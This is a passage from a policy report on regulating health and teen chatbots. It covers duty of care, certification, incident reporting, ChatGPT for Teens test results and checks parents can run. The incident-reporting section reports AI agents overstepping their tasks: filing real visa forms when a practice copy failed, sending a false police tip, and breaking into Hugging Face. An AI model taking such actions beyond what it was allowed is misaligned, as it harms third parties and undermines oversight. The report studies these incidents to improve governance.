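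Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, prefers targeted safeguards, such as a "child flag" that parents could switch on when they set up a device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content, but adults would not have to prove their age. Ambrose also supports parental controls, rules for conversations in which a child mentions suicide, and more research, but opposes age checks for everyone, bans on chatbots for minors, legal time limits, and vague definitions of harm. Ambrose warns that inconsistent state laws would make compliance harder without protecting children well.

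The disagreement is about whether legislators can list the important harms in advance. With a list, companies know what to do and inspectors can check that they did it. But even if a company follows every item, its users can still be hurt in a way nobody listed. A duty of care covers new harms, though companies may not know what it requires until a court decides, and cautious companies may refuse useful requests to avoid lawsuits.

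Both plans have weaknesses. A child flag doesn't protect children whose parents leave it off. Lawsuits come after the injury, when the company may no longer be able to pay. Character.AI, which families have accused of contributing to teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, but its technology may still be used under licence. Americans for Responsible Innovation also concedes that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, which a rule covering only the best-known products could encourage.

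The evidence on products supports some kind of general duty. In the simulated suicidal crises that Liao and colleagues ran, the worst chatbots behaved harmfully far more often than the best. A gap that wide suggests that the worst products could do much better with existing methods. A court would want to know this when deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care. The evidence is too weak for strict legal time limits, because the trials have not found a number of minutes at which use becomes harmful. Congress could combine the two plans by setting minimum rules for suicide and self-harm, where both sides want action, and adding a duty to test for other harms and publish the results.

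### Certification based on what a system can do

Liu and Liu propose requiring health assistants to be certified for what they demonstrably do, regardless of how they are advertised, to close the gap between medical devices and "wellness" products. An assistant that sorts symptoms by urgency, advises on medicines or responds to people in crisis would have to meet the requirements for those functions.

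The requirements would be stricter when the medical problems are more serious and urgent, the harm is irreversible, users can act more directly on the advice, or more people use the product. The insurer's assistant would rank high on the first three factors, because someone who follows wrong advice about a clot can die within days. It would rank lower on the fourth because the insurer has few members.

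Every certified product would have to handle crises safely, provide explanations in language its users understand, and protect their data. Auditors approved by a regulator, or accredited independently, would check companies' claims. App stores, insurers and hospitals could refuse products without a certificate, which would give the scheme some force even before a law required it. Companies that declined certification would still owe users a duty of care. Certified companies could receive limited protection from lawsuits, as long as injured people could get compensation another way, such as from an insurance fund.

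Liu and Liu illustrate the top tier with an imaginary mental-health assistant for people aged 13 to 25 that has more than a million monthly users. Before release, its maker would test it on crisis scenarios and check whether it treated similar users differently because of age, gender or language. After a critical incident, the maker would switch off the faulty feature within 24 hours where technically feasible and notify the regulator within 72 hours where the law required it. An independent board would then look for the cause. Responses to faults would range from ending one conversation to suspending the whole product, depending on how serious the fault was.

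Certifying products by what they can do would remove the incentive to market a clot checker as a wellness companion. General assistants are a difficult case because they can do everything on the list. Applied literally, the test would put ChatGPT in the top tier. Liu and Liu avoid this by limiting their proposal to products built for continuing conversations about health. They also warn that sorting conversations by sensitivity, which is part of the proposal, could require a general assistant to scan everything its users write. Limiting the scheme this way would leave out many of the people who now ask chatbots about their symptoms.

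Nobody has tried the full scheme, and Liu and Liu describe much of it as conceptual. Audits cost money, so small developers and poorer countries might struggle to take part. A regulator could begin with a trial covering only advice about emergencies and medicines, then check whether certified products gave fewer dangerous answers than similar uncertified ones.

### Monitoring after release

#### Reports from users and clinicians

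Britain's Yellow Card scheme lets patients and health workers tell the medicines regulator about suspected side effects. Dohnány and colleagues suggest a similar central platform for AI, open to users and to professionals such as teachers and therapists. A therapist might see only one patient whose delusions involve a chatbot, but the platform could connect their report to twenty similar ones.

A useful report includes the product and version, the date, what the person asked, what the assistant replied, what the person did next and what happened. A transcript would help most, but it contains private details, so people should be able to submit a report without one.

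If people submit *R* reports about a product with *N* users, and *q* is the share of harmed people who report, the rate of harm is *R*/(*qN*). Suppose a regulator receives 30 reports of serious harm in a year about an assistant with a million users. If 20% of harmed people report, 150 people were harmed, or 0.015% of users. If only 2% report, 1,500 were harmed, or 0.15%. The assistant in the worked example stops being worthwhile at 0.067%, so the regulator can't tell from these reports alone whether it is worthwhile.

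Companies could supply *N*. OpenAI's weekly figure for health questions suggests that they can already count the relevant users, and a regulator could require such counts by age group and model version. The share who report is harder to estimate. A person with a delusion may believe that only the chatbot is telling the truth, and someone who has slowly lost a skill may not notice. Publicity also changes the share. If a news story raises it from 5% to 10%, reports double even though the assistant is no more dangerous.

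Drug regulators partly work around the lack of a user count by comparing the mix of complaints about one product with the mix for others. Suppose 20 of 200 reports about one assistant mention delusions (10%), compared with 40 of 2,000 reports about all other assistants (2%). The share is five times as high, which is a good reason to investigate. But one widely shared story about that assistant could produce the same pattern, so establishing the cause would still take a study with a comparison group.

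#### Two months to notice a false police tip

Even a company that can inspect its own system's actions may take a long time to notice a fault. Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure about Claude, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, gives examples. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one case. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and the department processed none of them.

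In July, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Detecting and reporting the tip took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The site had marked the tip as spam, which limited the damage but also gave people outside Anthropic little reason to report it.

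These were tests and internal tasks rather than customers' conversations, and Anthropic called the impact minimal. The delay would matter much more in a public product. If a faulty update gave 50 people a day dangerous advice, finding it within a week would limit the number to 350, but after two months about 3,000 people would have received such advice.

Public reporting rules would not necessarily have revealed such cases sooner. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* examines a more serious incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI. Most of the law's reporting categories require death, injury or a link to catastrophic risk. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent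 investigation. GovAI concludes that the public learned of recent incidents through companies' own disclosures, their victims, outside researchers and government evaluators.

In response to Anthropic's disclosure, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing a process, according to Hoefer. Federal agencies then published incident practices for training advanced models, but these are voluntary. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened the time it took to notice the false tip. Regulators also need to ask how companies search for incidents, and to require the dates when each one began, was discovered and reached the authorities.

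The same reporting system should cover near misses. A false tip that lands in a spam folder injures nobody, but it shows that an agent will submit real forms when a practice site fails. If the system covers only injuries, other developers may not learn of the fault until one of their own agents causes serious damage.

#### Silent updates and reassessment

A developer can change the model behind an approved assistant without telling anyone, so regulators could require developers to give notice of updates, label each version and keep the previous version available for a time. Every conversation log and incident report should include the version, so that investigators can see whether complaints began after a change.

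Liu and Liu would let a company check minor releases itself, but major changes might need a new independent assessment. Liu and Liu count a new model, revised standing instructions, a new connected tool, a redesigned interface or a link to new personal data as major changes. A change that looks small to engineers, such as collapsing long answers, can still alter what users do.

Deployers should run their own checks as well as relying on notice of updates. The insurer could rerun its 596 scripted urgent cases every night. Suppose the assistant missed none of them when the insurer approved it, and a silent update then raised the true miss rate to 1%. If the cases are independent, the next run would reveal at least one miss more than 99% of the time. A single run would fail to detect a rise to 0.1% about 55% of the time, and running the same cases again would add little. The insurer therefore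 also needs to review samples of real conversations and add new cases regularly.

Changes outside the product can also make an old assessment unreliable. New medical guidance may make a once-correct answer wrong. A nurse line may close, leaving no one to catch the assistant's mistakes. Teenagers may start using a product that the company tested only on adults. For each such event, the approval should specify who must decide whether to restart testing, the deadline for that decision, and which functions stay off in the meantime.

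## What a user, parent or employer can check

A parent or small business usually has to decide whether to rely on an assistant long before any regulator rules on it. They can't run a trial or inspect the maker's logs, but they can read what the maker and outside testers have published, ask the product questions themselves, and watch how it affects the people who use it. These checks can expose a poor product, but they can't show that serious failures are rare.

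### Reading a maker's safety report

Makers describe the safety of their products in launch announcements, help pages and technical reports. A reader can check which version the makers tested, which users they tested it with, what they compared it with, and what they left out.

The version matters because a product can behave differently from the model inside it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced "stronger built-in safety protections" on 18 August 2026. ChatGPT for Teens consists of settings, filters and features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts it estimates belong to people aged 13 to 17, so a safety score for the underlying model doesn't show whether those protections work. An announced feature may also not be available yet, as with OpenAI's alerts to parents about eating disorders, which started on 10 September, more than three weeks after the announcement.

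If the maker tested the product on adults, or only with scripted messages, the results may not apply to a 13-year-old who hints at a problem. Makers also often compare a product only with its previous version. "60% fewer harmful replies" could then mean a fall from 5% to 2%, and a parent couldn't tell from that whether a child would be better off asking a school nurse.

Omissions are harder to spot, but vague wording can be a sign of them. OpenAI's help pages describe reminders that "may encourage breaks" and alerts to parents in "limited high-risk situations", which would still be accurate if the product rarely did either. Outside testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the launch would lead parents to expect that the chatbot would tell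 them if their child was in trouble, would not act like a friend, and would not simply do the homework. Parents need to know how often it fails at each of these. An employer can ask a supplier for such figures before signing a contract, and a refusal is a reason to consider other suppliers.

### Reading an independent rating

On 7 October 2026, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Its testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, ran about 2,000 prompts before the August launch and about 2,000 after it, according to the full report, *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers posed as teenagers on accounts with different ages and settings, and repeated many of the prompts in both rounds. The main failures were in five areas. OpenAI's responses come from Fried (2026), *Not safe for kids*.

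| Area | What the testers found | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to parents | No alerts from more than a dozen new accounts, after up to an hour of explicit talk about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Much of this testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking |
| Help in a crisis | No hotline, professional or medical service in 26% of the replies that needed one | Its own, larger data show an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s |
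| Talking like a friend | Replies nearly the same as before the launch, such as "You don't have to stop talking to me" | A general objection that the tests don't reflect how the safeguards work in practice |
| Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers | Teenagers could click "Show me the answer", or delete a prefix to leave the mode during hours their parents had set | The freedom to leave is intentional |
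| Age detection | Accounts registered to 19-year-olds stayed in adult mode for seven days, although testers said they were 13 | Detection relies on several signals and can take two weeks |

OpenAI's objection about the alerts has some merit. The company told the Institute that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The Institute then found that it had linked some of its accounts for less time and others for longer, but it did not publish how many of each. If only six accounts had been linked for long enough, getting no alerts from them would still be compatible with alerts in up to 39% of such conversations. Even at that rate, most conversations would produce no alert, so parents can't take the absence of one as a sign that all is well.

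The Institute's explanation is that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations, not on how serious a message is. This is less certain because it rests on four alerts, one of which came on 28 August, only three days after the second round of testing began.

The crisis figure also needs careful reading. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a referral. The share of replies to those prompts that gave one fell from 77% to 74% after the launch, a difference of about six replies, which could be chance. The share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, which is less likely to be chance. But the share that urged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, and the Institute did not count this as a referral. OpenAI's data don't answer the question either. If the company counted how often hotline information appeared, the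 count could have risen just because more teenagers were using ChatGPT.

The age test shows that a child who gives a false age can stay in adult mode for at least a week after saying they are 13. The test lasted half as long as OpenAI says detection can take, so it doesn't prove that detection never works.

The Institute doesn't average its scores. It gave ChatGPT the lowest rating for child safety because ChatGPT fell short of a 95% threshold for referrals on three kinds of severe harm. The testers also found that it refused romantic and sexual role-play and generally gave no instructions for self-harm, and clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound. The rating is a good reason not to rely on the parental controls, but it doesn't estimate how many teenagers come to harm. The Institute did not study real teenagers or compare ChatGPT with what they would otherwise do. The rating also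 doesn't show that ChatGPT has become worse since Common Sense Media (2025) called it "high risk", because the group has since changed its tests.

Funding and access to the product can affect a rating too. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). This funding could encourage lenient ratings, though a campaigning group may also gain attention from harsh ones. Companies can also restrict outside testing. According to written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), Character.AI's terms forbid users to misrepresent their affiliation, which testers may have to do when they pose as teenagers.

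### A test with 30 questions

Anyone can test an assistant on a subject where they can look up the right answers. Thirty questions take an hour or two:

1. Choose 30 different questions of the kind the assistant will really get. Find the answers in a reliable source, such as a medicine leaflet or the staff handbook.
2. Write down each answer, and what would count as a failure, before asking anything.
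3. Leave ten questions as they are. Reword ten the way a hurried person would type them. Add a personal circumstance to the last ten that changes the right answer.
4. Ask each question in a new conversation, with the usual account and settings and no real names or private details.
5. Count dangerous errors, harmless errors and needless refusals separately.

A healthy adult can usually take ibuprofen for a headache by following the instructions on the packet. The assistant should give the same answer when the question is misspelled, as in "hed killing me, ibuprofen ok??" If the person says they take warfarin, a blood thinner, the assistant should tell them to speak to a doctor or pharmacist first, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. An employer can run a similar check by asking about the holiday allowance of a part-time employee, which differs from that of a full-time employee.

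One dangerous error is enough reason not to use the assistant for that purpose. A clean result is much weaker evidence that the assistant is safe. By the rule of three, 30 correct answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, at which someone who asks ten questions a day would get about one bad answer a day. An assistant that fails 5% of the time would pass the whole test about one time in five. The ten questions with a personal circumstance are even weaker evidence on their own, because ten correct answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% by the exact calculation. The test is much better at detecting assistants that fail often, since one that fails 20% of the time would pass only about once in 800 attempts.

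These figures also apply to everyday use only if the test questions resemble real ones. A tester who already knows the answer tends to mention the facts that matter, but real users often left them out in the British trial of medical advice. A tester can partly correct for this by describing a situation to a relative or colleague and letting them decide what to type. The test is worth repeating after a major update, with some new questions.

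### Matching the check to the stakes

How much checking a task needs depends on whether a mistake can be undone, whether anyone would notice it, and who else might catch it.

| Use | Can a mistake be undone? | Would the user notice? | Who else might catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a letter | Usually, until it is sent | Yes, on a careful reading | A colleague or the recipient |
| Choosing a medicine dose | Perhaps not | Often only when symptoms appear | A pharmacist, if someone asks |
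| A teenager's nightly conversations | Less easily as time passes | Perhaps not, since each reply can look harmless | Perhaps nobody |

One careful reading is enough for most letters, if the reader checks the names, dates, amounts and promises. A resignation letter or an acceptance of a legal settlement needs a second reader, because the sender may not be able to withdraw it.

People should get medicine doses from the label, a doctor or a pharmacist rather than from an assistant, though the assistant can help them prepare questions for the doctor or pharmacist. If an assistant gave the wrong dose 2% of the time and a pharmacist caught 95% of those errors, one in 1,000 people who asked would still take a wrong dose. Asking the assistant again is a much weaker check because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

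Checking individual answers misses the main risk of a teenager's nightly conversations with a chatbot. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a 2025 Common Sense Media assessment that rated this use "unacceptable", reports that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, including emotional support. A parent can learn more from the teenager's sleep, friendships and mood than from a transcript. Reading every message also invades the teenager's privacy, damages trust and may drive them to another chatbot. ChatGPT's Quiet Hours setting shuts the app at times the parent chooses, but the Institute's testers got round it by changing the device's time zone. Charging the phone outside the bedroom is a simpler limit.

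### Signs of a side effect

Nobody has validated a checklist for these harms. Each of the following signs has some support in research, though the strength of the evidence varies:

- **Wanting the assistant more but enjoying it less.** Kirk and colleagues observed this pattern in their trial. A person who notices it can set fixed times for use and take personal problems to someone they trust.
- **Seeing less of other people.** The two-week break from AI that Zhao and colleagues tested led people to meet others more, so a similar break is a reasonable thing to try.
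- **Asking about the same worry again and again.** Reassurance can feed obsessive doubt, though the evidence on chatbots comes mainly from simulations. Someone who can't stop asking should see a doctor or therapist.
- **Growing certain of a belief that nobody else shares, especially while sleeping little.** This appears in case reports and clinical records. It needs prompt medical help, whether or not a chatbot caused it.
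- **Doing worse without the assistant.** The Turkish students who had practised maths with GPT-4 showed this in their exam. Doing some tasks unaided every week would reveal such a loss.

Long hours are a weaker sign, because their link with loneliness may not be causal.

One person's break is also weak evidence, because sleep and mood change for many other reasons. It helps to keep a short diary for two weeks before the break and during it. Zhao and colleagues studied adults who mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so nobody knows how a teenager who depends on a chatbot for comfort would react to losing it suddenly. It is safer to arrange other support first. Tom Siegel, who heads the Institute, similarly advised parents in an interview with Fried to talk to teenagers about AI and make sure they can get help elsewhere.

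If a child mentions suicide, to a chatbot or anyone else, a parent should ask about it directly without waiting for an alert, stay with the child, and contact a crisis line (988 in the United States) or emergency services.

### Does this shift responsibility to users?

Advice like this can make it too easy for a company to avoid blame when a child is hurt, because it could point to controls that the parents never switched on. Fairplay (2025), a children's advocacy group, argued that OpenAI should not aim ChatGPT at minors until someone has proved it safe for them. One of Fairplay's lawyers later objected that the teen version does not restrict ChatGPT's long-term memory unless a parent uses the controls (Canadian Lawyer, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*). Using the controls is also harder for parents who have little time or confidence with technology.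 The Youth AI Safety Institute wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls on social media fail most families, who don't understand or adopt them.

People are using these products now, and a precaution can protect them without excusing the maker. Siegel, for example, advises parents and also wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. Users know their own circumstances better than any company does, but they can't find rare failures on their own. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 questions without an error, so 100 households would have to run the 30-question test and pool their results. The maker can run that many questions overnight, and only the maker can repair the product for everyone.

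A safeguard that requires users to act should count only for those who do. If 10% of parents linked their accounts to their teenagers' accounts, and alerts caught 80% of crises among those teenagers, the alerts would catch only 8% of crises among all teenagers. A safeguard that is on by default would reach far more of them.

Employers can shift responsibility in the same way by telling staff to check everything an assistant writes without giving them time to do it. If the assistant saves 20 minutes on a report but a proper check takes 25 minutes, the employer should stop using it for that task.
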